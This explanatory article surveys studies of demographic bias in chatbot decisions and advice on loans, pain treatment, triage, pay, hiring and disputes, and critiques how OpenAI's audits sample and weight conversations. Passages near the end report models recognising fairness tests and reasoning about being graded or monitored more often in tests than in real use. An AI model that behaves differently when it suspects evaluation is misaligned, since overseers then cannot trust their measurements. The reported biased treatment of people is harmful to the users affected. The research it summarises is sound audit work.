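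An anchor can also carry its own bias. The hiring prompts used the candidate's previous salary as the anchor and gave every candidate for a job the same one. In real use, a chatbot that based its offers on previous pay would offer women less if they had been paid less in their last jobs, but this test would show almost no gap.

### A test of yes-or-no decisions

Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic ran a targeted test with mostly opposite results in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They used a language model to help write prompts about 70 decisions that someone might one day hand to a chatbot, such as whether to approve a loan. Each prompt describes a person and asks for a yes or no, where yes is the better outcome for that person. The researchers varied the person's age, gender and race, either stating them outright or using a name to suggest race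 and gender.

Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, favoured women over men and non-White people over White people, and was less favourable to older people. The effects were smaller when a name was the only cue to race and gender.

Tamkin and colleagues measured these differences in log-odds. If *p* is the probability of a yes, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A group's score is its log-odds minus those of the comparison group, so zero means no difference. Multiplying the comparison group's odds by *e*^*s*, where *s* is the score, gives the group's odds, which can then be converted to a probability.

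The advantage for women was about 0.3. Since e^0.3 is about 1.35, a woman's odds of a yes were about 1.35 times a man's. What this means in percentage points depends on the starting point:

- If men get a yes 50% of the time, their odds are 1. Women's odds are 1.35, which is a probability of about 57%.
- If men get a yes 90% of the time, their odds are 9. Women's odds are about 12.1, which is a probability of about 92%.

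The same score therefore corresponds to a difference of 7 percentage points in one case and 2 in the other. Even the 2-point difference means that women are turned down about a quarter less often (7.6% of the time instead of 10%). For comparison, a score of 1.0 would raise a probability from 50% to 73%.

This study and the Stanford one may point in different directions for several reasons. They tested different models, and asking for a favourable decision is different from asking for a price. The cue may also matter, because an explicit mention of race can trigger safeguards that may sometimes overcorrect. The smaller effects with names fit this explanation but don't prove it.

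A rerun on GPT-4 helps to separate these possibilities. Bai, Wang and colleagues, in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, put the 70 decisions to GPT-4 in December 2023. When the prompt stated gender, the model answered yes for 90.3% of women and 89.5% of men; when it used names, the figures were 88.6% and 88.9%. The model answered yes slightly more often for Black people than for White people when the prompt stated race (90.8% against 89.2%), but not when it used names (88.5% against 88.9%).

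GPT-4 treated groups almost equally on one targeted test, but the version that Salinas and colleagues tested, released within a few weeks of that test, showed a 12% gap on another. The form of the question probably explains much of this difference. Salinas and colleagues asked for numbers because they suspected that yes-or-no answers were too coarse to reveal some biases. If a model would approve nearly everyone, a moderate preference for one group will rarely change the decision.

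Averaging across decisions can hide a preference, as it can in a conversation audit. Suppose a model approves everyone in nine decisions and half of all men in a tenth. If women have a log-odds advantage of 0.3 in the tenth, the overall approval rate is 95% for men and 95.7% for women. The difference between those two averages in log-odds is only 0.17. GPT-4's near-equal percentages are therefore not directly comparable with Claude 2.0's score of 0.3.

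### Reruns on newer models

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, reused the Anthropic scenarios to test GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They rewrote 65 of the scenarios so that the versions for different groups differed only in race, gender and the accompanying grammar. They also calculated the log-odds directly from the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no".

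Both models still favoured Black people, and Qwen also favoured women. The result on race was therefore in the same direction as in 2023, despite a change of developer, a newer model and tighter wording.

Christian and Mazor also compared each answer with the model's answer to a version that mentioned neither race nor gender. GPT-4.1's answers moved by 3.85 in log-odds on average, and Qwen's by 1.34. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier score of 0.3, because they count movement in either direction, including movement that affects all groups alike, whereas the earlier score counts only a consistent lean towards one group. A large shift in log-odds may also have no practical effect. For example, going from 8 to 11.85 raises the probability of a yes from 99.97% to 99.999%.

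Telling the models not to discriminate reduced their bias between groups but did not remove it. It also moved GPT-4.1's answers further from those it gave without the person's race and gender, raising the average distance from 3.85 to 4.85. Asking the model to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender raised the distance to 9.24. In one scholarship scenario, this instruction turned a preference for men into a larger preference for women. Removing the information, putting the question to a fresh copy of the model and giving its answer to the first copy worked much better.

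Other recent studies used different questions as well as different models, so they can't show whether the gaps in suggested car offers have narrowed. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), by Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, tested six models that run on a user's own computer by having them choose between two first names to fill a blank in a sentence. Across 300,000 answers, the models preferred names that were older, more popular, White and less stereotypically male. Gender had the strongest effect and race the weakest, and the preferences depended heavily on the sentence. Preferring a name in a sentence is only indirect evidence that a model would give worse advice about a person.

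*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) is closer to the Stanford study. The researchers varied first names and pronouns in requests for negotiation advice to GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models. They based the requests on how professionals had used an AI negotiation coach. They also allowed open-ended answers, from which they extracted salaries and other terms of employment. They still found gender bias. However, they deliberately gave the models little information about the candidates, so the result may apply less to advice for users who supply more details.

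A replication by Vohra and Ravikiran found much less bias. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, they fixed their analysis in advance and tested hiring, lending and medical triage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Whether the model rated or ranked the applicants affected the results about as much as the names did.

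## What targeted tests have found in medicine, pay, hiring and personal disputes

Results from targeted tests differ from one another almost as much as they differ from those of OpenAI's audit. In hiring and pay alone, researchers have found chatbots favouring men, favouring women and treating both about the same. The results depend heavily on which groups the researchers compared and what they asked the chatbot to produce.

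### Pain treatment

Doctors in the United States give racial and ethnic minority patients less pain treatment than White patients, and a model trained on medical text could learn to do the same. In 2021, Logé and colleagues introduced Q-Pain, a set of test cases about pain, and found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Richard Young and Alice Matthews tested 17 much newer models on 50 of the Q-Pain cases and six of their own. They ran the tests in November 2026 on models including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Only the patient's race and sex changed between versions of a case. The prompt either stated them or suggested them with a name, although the named Q-Pain versions also kept pronouns. The model rated the patient's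 pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. The researchers collected 58,080 answers and compared each group with White men on the same case.

None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Because a test that is too small can also produce this result, they checked how large a difference the data could rule out. For pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference was 0.17 points, and they could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons.

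The opioid results are less precise. Most differences were within 10 percentage points, but covering all of them would have required a margin of about 16 points. The Q-Pain cases are also a poor test of whether a model withholds opioids unfairly, because the reference answer is always to offer one. In nine of the 17 setups that Young and Matthews ran on these cases, the model offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, which leaves little room for a gap between groups to appear.

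Six differences remained statistically significant under a less strict correction, which accounted only for the comparisons within each model and setting. All six favoured Black patients and occurred when the prompt stated the patient's race. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in reasoning mode offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated that number every time, so the researchers removed the ratings. Later, Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than White men's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two names used for White men, Greg Baker. If the researchers had used only that name for White men, they might have reported a racial gap.

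Answers varied far more between models than between patients within any one model. The share recommending the high dose for a White man ranged from 6% to 93% across models. The study's main weakness is its narrow format, with a single prompt and a short structured answer. Young and Matthews also chose their hypotheses after seeing some of the results, so they call their analysis exploratory.

Their result agrees with an earlier one by Cameron Young and colleagues, who found that race and sex did not affect how GPT-4 and Gemini rated pain or recommended opioids in 40 real cases. It is less consistent with *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models in which Qwen's answers suggested that women needed less pain medication.

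### Emergency care

The best-known medical study reached a much more worrying conclusion, partly because it covered different groups. For *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 500 emergency cases. Each case had a control version with no social details and 23 others with a label such as Black, unhoused, high-income or transgender. GPT-4o and eight open-weight models (which anyone can download) answered four multiple-choice questions about each version, giving 432,000 answers.

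For each question, the researchers measured how far each group's average answer was from the control's, ignoring the direction, and averaged the distances. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the nine models, where 100% is the full width of the answer scale:

| Question | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| What further tests are needed? | 0.3% | 1.2% |
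| Should the patient be admitted? | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Is a mental health assessment needed? | 2.2% | 25.0% |

Mental health assessments account for nearly all of the large gaps. The other scores are small and measure the size of a gap but not its direction, so chance could explain part of each, especially because the researchers asked each question only once per version.

The mental health results are harder to dismiss. One case described a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment when the patient was described as gay, bisexual or transgender, but not in the control version. Two physicians saw no medical reason for the assessment.

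However, the label "heterosexual" had the same effect in this case, and in four of the five published examples. Some of the gap therefore seems to come from mentioning sexuality at all, which the control version doesn't do. This can't explain the whole gap, because Omar and colleagues also report that models recommended assessments about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual ones.

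An expanded version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. It covered 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers from nine models, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), a report in the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation, adds that the key differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It also repeats the study's finding that models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. That ratio compares the models' recommendations with a medical standard rather than with their answers about other patients, so if a model recommends too many assessments for everyone, the ratio will include those too.

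The two medical studies differ less on race than their headlines suggest. In the 2024 version, the nine models together were only 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to call a case urgent when the patient was Black, Indigenous, unhoused or transgender. For Black patients, this is the opposite of the undertreatment found in human medicine, although needlessly treating a case as urgent or admitting a patient can also do harm. The clearest gaps involved sexuality, housing and income, none of which Young and Matthews tested. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients, for instance. In emergency triage, Jarrett and colleagues, whose work Young and Matthews cite, similarly found that homelessness and a psychiatric history led models to give patients the wrong priority, but race, language and insurance did not.

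### Salaries

Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, found that suggested salaries for equally qualified candidates can vary by as much as 5%, one of the most widely quoted figures on pay. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B with 320 first names, the same list that OpenAI later used for its racial comparisons. In the main salary test, each model suggested a salary based on a short biography without gendered language, and only the name at the top changed between versions.

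With biographies, the gap between women and men was at most 1.8%. The 5% figure is the largest gap between groups defined by both race and gender. The gaps were larger without biographies, just as they were larger in the car prompts without details. Llama 3's suggested salaries for surgeons ranged from 10% below the average for Black women to 13% above it for White men.

Without biographies, the average gender gap in this study was 3.75% for Llama 3 and 1.13% for GPT-3.5. These averages include only the occupations in which the gap was statistically significant (12 of 28 for Llama 3 and four of 28 for GPT-3.5), so the average over all 28 occupations would probably be smaller.

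The gap persists in newer models. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, an October 2026 study, tested negotiation advice from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models. Across 6,000 requests that stated the person's gender, the models suggested an average of $2,408 more for men (95% confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720). When only names signalled gender, in 20,000 requests per model, all four models still suggested more for men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 to $15,915 depending on the model.

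On a salary of $100,000, those two figures would be about 1.6% and 16%. The researchers put more weight on the consistent direction of the results than on any average, because the average depends heavily on how each model is weighted. The main weakness is the lack of detail about the candidates. The 2024 study also found its largest gaps where such detail was lacking.

### Hiring decisions

The results differ in direction when models decide whom to interview. Gao, Jiang and Yan (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026) asked 14 models to screen applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. For each model, they created 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. The model answered yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

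GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White applicants. It accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference, divided by the total number of pairs, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Net rates in conversation audits are calculated the same way. Kline, Rose and Walters had found a gap of about 1.6 points among human employers in a field experiment with large US companies.

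Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black applicants, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. GPT-4o mini, the source of most of OpenAI's detailed audit results, favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with results for gender favoured women. The largest gender gap was 5.8 points, in Claude 3 Haiku.

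Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected their models from one bias to the opposite one, then moved closer to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, since GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. But the evidence for the earlier, pro-White stage comes from a single model, and the study tested each model with just one prompt that allowed a one-word answer.

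Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether question format could explain such disagreements. Lukk had earlier found that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tried the same comparison in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people.

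The reversal did not appear. In hiring decisions, the racial gap was 0.2 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant after correction. These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, because only two of their 13 newer models had significant racial gaps much above one point, and pooling models would hide some of those gaps.

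Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether the models could detect that they were being tested. When the same application appeared under four names, the models always ranked the four equally, and when asked what the request was for, they usually called it a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore had the models rank applicants of varying quality, mixing the names so that no single request looked like a test. The models then gave that explanation unprompted only 2% of the time, and there was still no significant gap between groups. In these rankings, being listed first helped an applicant at least as much as belonging to any group.

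The study has only 12 basic applications in each domain. Its evidence is strongest for hiring, where the researchers could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study. They could not rule out a penalty that large for rankings in lending or triage.

Some researchers still find large effects in hiring. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the language of job advertisements and tested six open-weight models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Wording that hinted at excluding some groups lowered the scores of non-White candidates (effect size 0.65 to 0.76), and wording that emphasised traits such as assertiveness lowered women's scores (0.31). These figures are rank-biserial correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one set of scores is higher than another, so a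 value of 0.7 could reflect a small difference that appears in most comparisons. The researchers traced most of the effect to prompts that stated the candidate's race or gender, so it may be weaker for a résumé that contains only a name.

The cover-letter result in *Bias Transmission in Large Language Models* (Morehouse, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which Eloundou and colleagues cite, suggests that a model can also have stereotyped associations that do not affect its decisions. The evidence comes from one older model, GPT-4, and Morehouse and colleagues call for more systematic study of the link between associations and decisions.

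Together, the newer studies suggest that a chatbot might be slightly more likely to recommend interviewing a woman and also suggest paying her less. Nghiem and colleagues found something close to this in two models. When asked to choose the best candidate from a list of eight names, GPT-3.5 picked White women's names most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. But when given biographies, both models offered women lower pay than men in nearly every occupation with a significant gap. This may be because a model treats a question about pay as a request to estimate what such a person earns, and a question about whom to hire as a decision in which it should be fair, but none of the researchers tested that directly.

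### Personal disputes

The tests so far mostly concern people whom the chatbot assesses for someone else. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead studied first-person fairness, or how fairly the chatbot treats its own user, with a set of 1,298 scenarios called GAMA-Bench. In each scenario, the user admits to having treated someone badly and asks for the chatbot's opinion. In one, the user runs a small beekeeping business with a partner, has spent the money set aside for the bees' winter sugar, and tells the partner to trust the user's vision. The prompt begins "I am a man" in one version and "I am a woman" in the other.

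The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi 2.5. They also used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, to record features of each answer such as the number of punitive words, the share devoted to empathy and whether it placed all the blame on the user.

In disputes between couples, all ten models were harsher on men. On average, they placed full blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women, rated men's behaviour 0.40 points more serious on a five-point scale, and devoted a smaller share of their answers to empathy when judging men. The gap in full blame ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. GPT-5.4 fully blamed men 90% of the time and women 68% of the time.

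These differences are large, but the prompts about couples gave the man a girlfriend and the woman a boyfriend, so the models may have been reacting to the gender of the person who was wronged. The other half of the test, on disputes at work or in public, never gave the other person's gender. In those disputes, the gap in full blame fell to about 6 points, and the average gap in seriousness almost disappeared. A test with same-sex couples would help show how much of the larger gap depends on the partner's gender.

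The results only partly support one possible defense of the harsher answers, that a man's aggression is more likely to cause injury. Among the scenarios for couples, those with minor violence had the largest gaps in punitive words and seriousness. But they had the smallest gap in full blame, at 19 points, compared with 26 points for invasions of privacy such as checking a partner's messages.

The scoring was fairly reliable. When Si and colleagues replaced the judge with GPT-5.4, the direction of the gap stayed the same in 97.5% of 120 comparisons. Three people who did not know the user's gender also compared 200 pairs of answers, and the judge agreed with the majority between 76% and 83% of the time, depending on the feature. Still, any mention of "your girlfriend" or "your boyfriend" in an answer could bias the judge by revealing the user's gender, as pronouns might have done in OpenAI's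 audit.

All the scenarios also involve a user who is clearly in the wrong, so they provide little evidence about how chatbots treat men and women who ask for ordinary relationship advice or describe a dispute in which both sides have reasonable arguments.

### Whether large gaps are typical

Researchers often choose subjects in which people are known to discriminate. This makes sense if the aim is to find harm, but the gaps they report are then not a representative sample of what chatbots do. The choice of subject doesn't fully explain the results, though, because some tests of pain treatment and hiring, both obvious places to look for bias, have produced null or reversed results.

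Choosing which result to emphasise within a study may matter more. The 5% pay gap, the $15,915 pay gap and the 25% score for mental health assessments are each the largest of several figures. Some of these differences are clearly real, but the largest of many estimates tends to be too high. Suppose a chatbot has no bias in any of 20 domains, and each estimated gap has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the estimates are independent, there is about a 61% chance that at least one will show a gap of more than 4 points.

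Selective publication is harder to assess. Young and Matthews cite two reviews, covering 38 and 92 studies, that describe bias as pervasive in medical uses of AI. Reviews will overstate how common bias is if researchers are less likely to write up null results or journals are less likely to accept them. The studies here don't measure how often this happens, but some null results do get published, including the one by Cameron Young and colleagues in the journal *Pain*. Reversed results may be as publishable as expected ones, so selection could exaggerate gaps in either direction.

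Studies with a main analysis fixed in advance are a better check, since they leave less room to pick a striking result afterwards. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed theirs in advance and found no significant gap, but one such study, covering three domains, is too little to judge the rest by. For now, it seems reasonable to treat the large gaps as evidence about particular questions and groups, and to be sceptical of any single figure for how biased chatbots are in general.

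The table lists the main results. "Points" means percentage points unless the table gives another scale.

| Study | Domain | Identity cue | Outcome | Size and direction of gap | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Matthews | Pain treatment | Stated race and sex, or name | Pain rating, opioid decision | None significant across the study; ratings within 0.17 of 10 on Q-Pain cases | 17, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
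| Omar and colleagues (2024 version) | Emergency care | Stated social label | Mental health assessment | 2.2% to 25.0% average distance from control; more for LGBTQIA+ and unhoused patients | GPT-4o and eight open-weight models |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Pay | First name | Suggested salary, with biography | Up to 1.8% by gender, mostly favouring men; up to 5% by race and gender | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B |
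| *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* | Pay | Stated gender | Suggested salary | $2,408 more for men | GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models |
| *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* | Pay | First name | Suggested salary | $1,594 to $15,915 more for men | GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models |
| Gao and colleagues | Hiring | Full name | Phone interview | GPT-3.5: 2.12 points for White applicants; newer models: none, or up to 3.01 points for Black applicants | 14, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini |
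| Vohra and Ravikiran | Hiring, lending, triage | Full name | Rating, decision, ranking | None of 36 comparisons significant | Five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Hiring | Mainly stated race or gender | Recruiter's score | Effect size 0.65 to 0.76 against non-White candidates and 0.31 against women, with certain job advertisements | Six open-weight models |
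| Si and colleagues | Disputes between couples | Stated gender, with partner's gender also changed | Full blame | 23 points more often for men | Ten, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| Si and colleagues | Disputes at work or in public | Stated gender | Full blame | 6 points more often for men | The same ten |

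## Which conversations are counted: sampling, weighting and rare high-stakes uses

An average of under 0.1% could in principle include the large gaps that some targeted tests find, if those gaps affect questions that people rarely ask. OpenAI's figures suggest that this dilution, though the simplest explanation, accounts for only part of the disagreement between audits and targeted tests.

### How a rare domain disappears from an average

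Suppose auditors divide all conversations into domains, such as health, law and code. The overall rate is

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the share of conversations in domain *k*, *r*ₖ is the bias rate within that domain, and the sum runs over all the domains. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose one domain makes up 0.5% of conversations and has a bias rate of 10%. It adds 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points, to the overall rate. If the other 99.5% of conversations have a bias rate of 0.05%, they add about the same amount, and the overall rate is just under 0.1%. The developer could truthfully report a rate below one in a thousand, even though the rate in that one domain is one in ten and the domain produces about half of all harmful pairs.

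A share of 0.5% is not unusually small. Eloundou and colleagues found that 30.1% of prompts fitted one of the 66 common tasks on their list, so the average task had a share of about 0.46%. They did not publish the share of each task or domain, so nobody outside OpenAI can fill in the formula for ChatGPT.

The researchers compared models using a random sample of 20,000 conversations, and a sample of that size would contain about 100 from the domain in this example. If each conversation yields one pair of answers that either matches a harmful stereotype or doesn't, the auditors would expect to find about 10 harmful pairs. The standard error would be 3 percentage points, so a typical 95% confidence interval for the domain would run from about 4% to 16%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to raise concern if the auditors examined the domain separately. The overall rate, *R*, would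 be much less informative. If the developer halved the domain's rate to 5%, *R* would fall by only 0.025 percentage points, which is about its standard error (0.022 percentage points).

Bias in a rare use can still affect many people when a chatbot is large. Suppose a billion people each start one conversation a week and the chatbot knows all their names. Five million of those conversations fall in the domain. If each prompt has two kinds of answer, a net rate of 10% means that about 500,000 people a week would get a different kind of answer if they had a name from the other group.

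### Whose messages OpenAI sampled

An audit's weights come from its sampling frame. OpenAI's frame was limited to first messages in English that subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, sent between late 2023 and 9 January 2024, and that OpenAI had permission to analyse in this way.

Eloundou and colleagues used 10,000 of these messages to draw up their list of tasks, then had a language model sort about 11.4 million more. They set aside a random sample of 100,000 to measure overall rates and kept up to 20,000 prompts for each task. Removing duplicates left 1.1 million prompts.

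Several of these choices could push the result up or down, most clearly the researchers' decision to supply a name in every test. Their figure is therefore a rate for chats in which ChatGPT has the user's name, which was true of about 15% of chats. If ChatGPT showed no name bias in the other 85%, the rate over all chats would be below 0.015%, and the example above would involve 75,000 people instead of 500,000. The real reduction is probably smaller, because users also reveal who they are in other ways. The 15% may also be atypical, because names often come with particular kinds of request, such as help with a résumé.

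The researchers also removed prompts that mentioned the user's name or that stated or implied the user's gender or race. They could not sensibly replay a message that begins "As a mother of two" as though a man had sent it. They describe the removed share as minuscule, so the effect on the overall average must be small. The effect on particular domains could be larger if the removed messages were mostly about subjects such as pregnancy, résumés or discrimination at work. The direction of this effect is hard to predict, because identity may matter more when it is part of the question, but stating it outright can also trigger a chatbot's safeguards, as Salinas and colleagues found.

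Using only first messages could also make the measured bias too low or too high. In a longer conversation, the chatbot learns more about the user and has more opportunities to treat them differently. But the extra facts could reduce the influence of the user's name, as a guide price did when GPT-4 suggested offers for a car.

Including only paying users who allowed the analysis probably lowers the rate, if it has any effect. Subscribers may use ChatGPT more for work such as programming, where the judge model found few stereotypes, and people with the most private questions may be the least willing to share their data. These effects are plausible but have not been measured. Even a guess is difficult for languages other than English, because the biases may vary by language.

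The sample is also nearly three years old. By 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on work such as browsing the web, sending messages and making purchases for users, none of which appears in a list of tasks from 2023.

The list is also limited because the researchers chose its entries for being common. They started with the 20 most frequent domains and kept nine that were coherent and did not overlap. None of the nine covers personal finance or relationships, and no task covers negotiating a salary or deciding what to offer for a car. Messages on those subjects could still appear in the random sample, but they have no separate rate. The breakdown by task therefore can't confirm or contradict the targeted tests on several of the subjects where those tests found large gaps.

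### What each published percentage counts

OpenAI's publications contain three similar-looking figures for harmful gender stereotypes, and each has a different denominator:

| Published figure | Pairs of answers it covers | How it weights them |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | All pairs from a random sample of prompts | By how often people send each kind of prompt |
| Under 1% | Only pairs in which the name changed the answer | By how often such pairs occur |
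| Under 1 in 1,000 | Pairs from the 66 listed tasks | Equally across nine domains, and equally across the tasks in each |

The figure of under 1% is the hardest to interpret. It comes from OpenAI's public summary, which does not explain how the researchers separated differences caused by the name from those caused by chance. Both 1% and 0.1% are upper limits, so readers can't use them to work out the real share of pairs in which names changed the answer. That share would be a tenth if both limits were exact values.

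In the equally weighted average, each domain counts for 11.1% regardless of how much people use it. A task's weight depends on how many tasks share its domain. Restaurant recommendations, one of five travel tasks, count for 2.2% of the average, and grammar checks, one of ten education tasks, count for 1.1%. The average excludes the 70% of prompts that fit no task.

This odd weighting provides a useful check on dilution. Health and law together make up 22% of the equally weighted average, almost certainly far more than their share of ordinary use, since all nine domains together cover only 30.1% of prompts. Yet the average for GPT-4o mini was still below 0.1%. The nine rates must therefore add up to less than 0.9%, so no single domain's rate can have exceeded 0.9% unless another's was negative.

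The judge model therefore found few harmful stereotypes in health and in law, as well as in the overall mix. The small share of health and legal questions in ordinary use doesn't explain OpenAI's low figures for those domains, and weighting these conversations more heavily would not by itself produce a result like the Stanford study's. Some narrow kinds of question within a task such as "provide medical advice" could still have a high rate of harmful stereotypes, and the judge may have missed harms that don't look like stereotypes.

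### The case for real messages

The main argument for sampling real conversations is that researchers' prompts may be nothing like what people ask. Eloundou and colleagues tested this with prompts that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic wrote about 70 decisions, such as loan approvals. They mixed all 18,900 versions of those prompts with 18,900 random English chats, including chats that fitted none of their tasks. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (here 1,536) that a model calculates so that texts with similar content get similar lists.

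Next, they ran *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm, without labels for the texts' sources. The algorithm starts with two central points, assigns each text to the nearer one, moves each point to the average position of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. In each of ten runs, the two groups matched the two sources at least 99.7% of the time. With up to ten groups, the separation was still at least 97%.

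The researchers conclude that no one can assume a bias in ranking people will have the same impact in ordinary chats, so each needs its own study. That seems right, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the 99.7% figure suggests. The decision prompts are 270 versions of each of 70 scenarios, and all of them follow a description of a person with a yes-or-no question, so the algorithm may have separated the texts by format as much as by subject. The experiment also used only one set of targeted prompts. The algorithm might have placed the Stanford prompts, which imitate a user asking for advice, closer to real chats.

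Even if a small but important minority of users did ask chatbots to help them make decisions about people, we would still expect almost perfect separation. An error rate of 0.3% on 37,800 texts is about 113 texts. If all of them were real chats that the algorithm grouped with the decisions, they would make up 0.6% of the chats, slightly more than the share of the high-risk domain in the example above.

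Another advantage of real messages is that a model is less likely to treat them as a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same job application under four names, the models usually recognised a test of fairness. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes using another model to search GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how someone would grade or monitor it. These signs were common in some purpose-built tests but very rare when GPT-5.6 Sol continued real past conversations.

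A model can still recognize a test that replays real work. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its employees, with another model simulating the software tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations. The problem is probably smaller for an audit like the one in 2024, because a single text message contains fewer clues than a long coding task with simulated tools. It could grow as a larger share of chatbot use involves tools.

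### Why a rare use can still matter most

Frequency measures how many people a bias reaches, but not how badly it affects them. To include severity, let *s*ₖ be the average harm from one biased answer in domain *k*. The expected harm per conversation is then

*D* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ*s*ₖ

An audit that reports only *R* treats every biased answer as equally severe, so a stereotyped hero in a bedtime story counts as much as advice that leads someone to go without pain relief. In the earlier example, the rare domain produces half of the harmful pairs. If each of those does 100 times as much harm as a harmful pair elsewhere, the domain accounts for about 99% of the total harm.

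This is a strong reason to look at rare uses separately, but a weaker reason to replace *R* with *D*, because there are no agreed values for *s*ₖ and auditors could get almost any ranking of chatbots by choosing different ones. Publishing a rate for each domain avoids this problem because readers can then decide for themselves how serious each domain is.

The argument also shows only that a high rate of bias in a rare domain would matter, not that the rate is high. Recent tests of pain treatment and hiring, both high-stakes domains that people worry about, have often found small gaps or none.

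### Fairness scores in OpenAI's later system cards

OpenAI has since compared new models using a much smaller test of more than 600 prompts, which it chose because GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias on them. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the user begins with a greeting such as "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian", the chatbot greets them by name, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o rates the difference between the answers, as it did in 2024.

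Difficult prompts make the test far more efficient. If 0.1% of random prompts produce a harmful pair, 600 of them would be expected to produce less than one, which is too few to compare two models. If the rate for difficult prompts is 1%, 600 of them would produce about six. Running each prompt many times with different names would give a more precise score for this particular set.

OpenAI intended the prompts to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary use, so it divides the score by ten and calls the result the expected difference in biased answers. Whether that is a good estimate depends on the model. If *d* is a model's rate on the difficult prompts and *t* is its rate in typical use, then *d*/10 equals *t* only if *d* is exactly ten times *t*. These invented figures show how the estimate can fail:

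| Model | Difficult prompts | Typical use | Score after dividing by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, used to choose the prompts | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Newer model, with the same improvement everywhere | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Newer model, with most of its improvement on the difficult prompts | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.02% |

The two newer models get the same score, but one has four times as much bias in typical use as the score implies.

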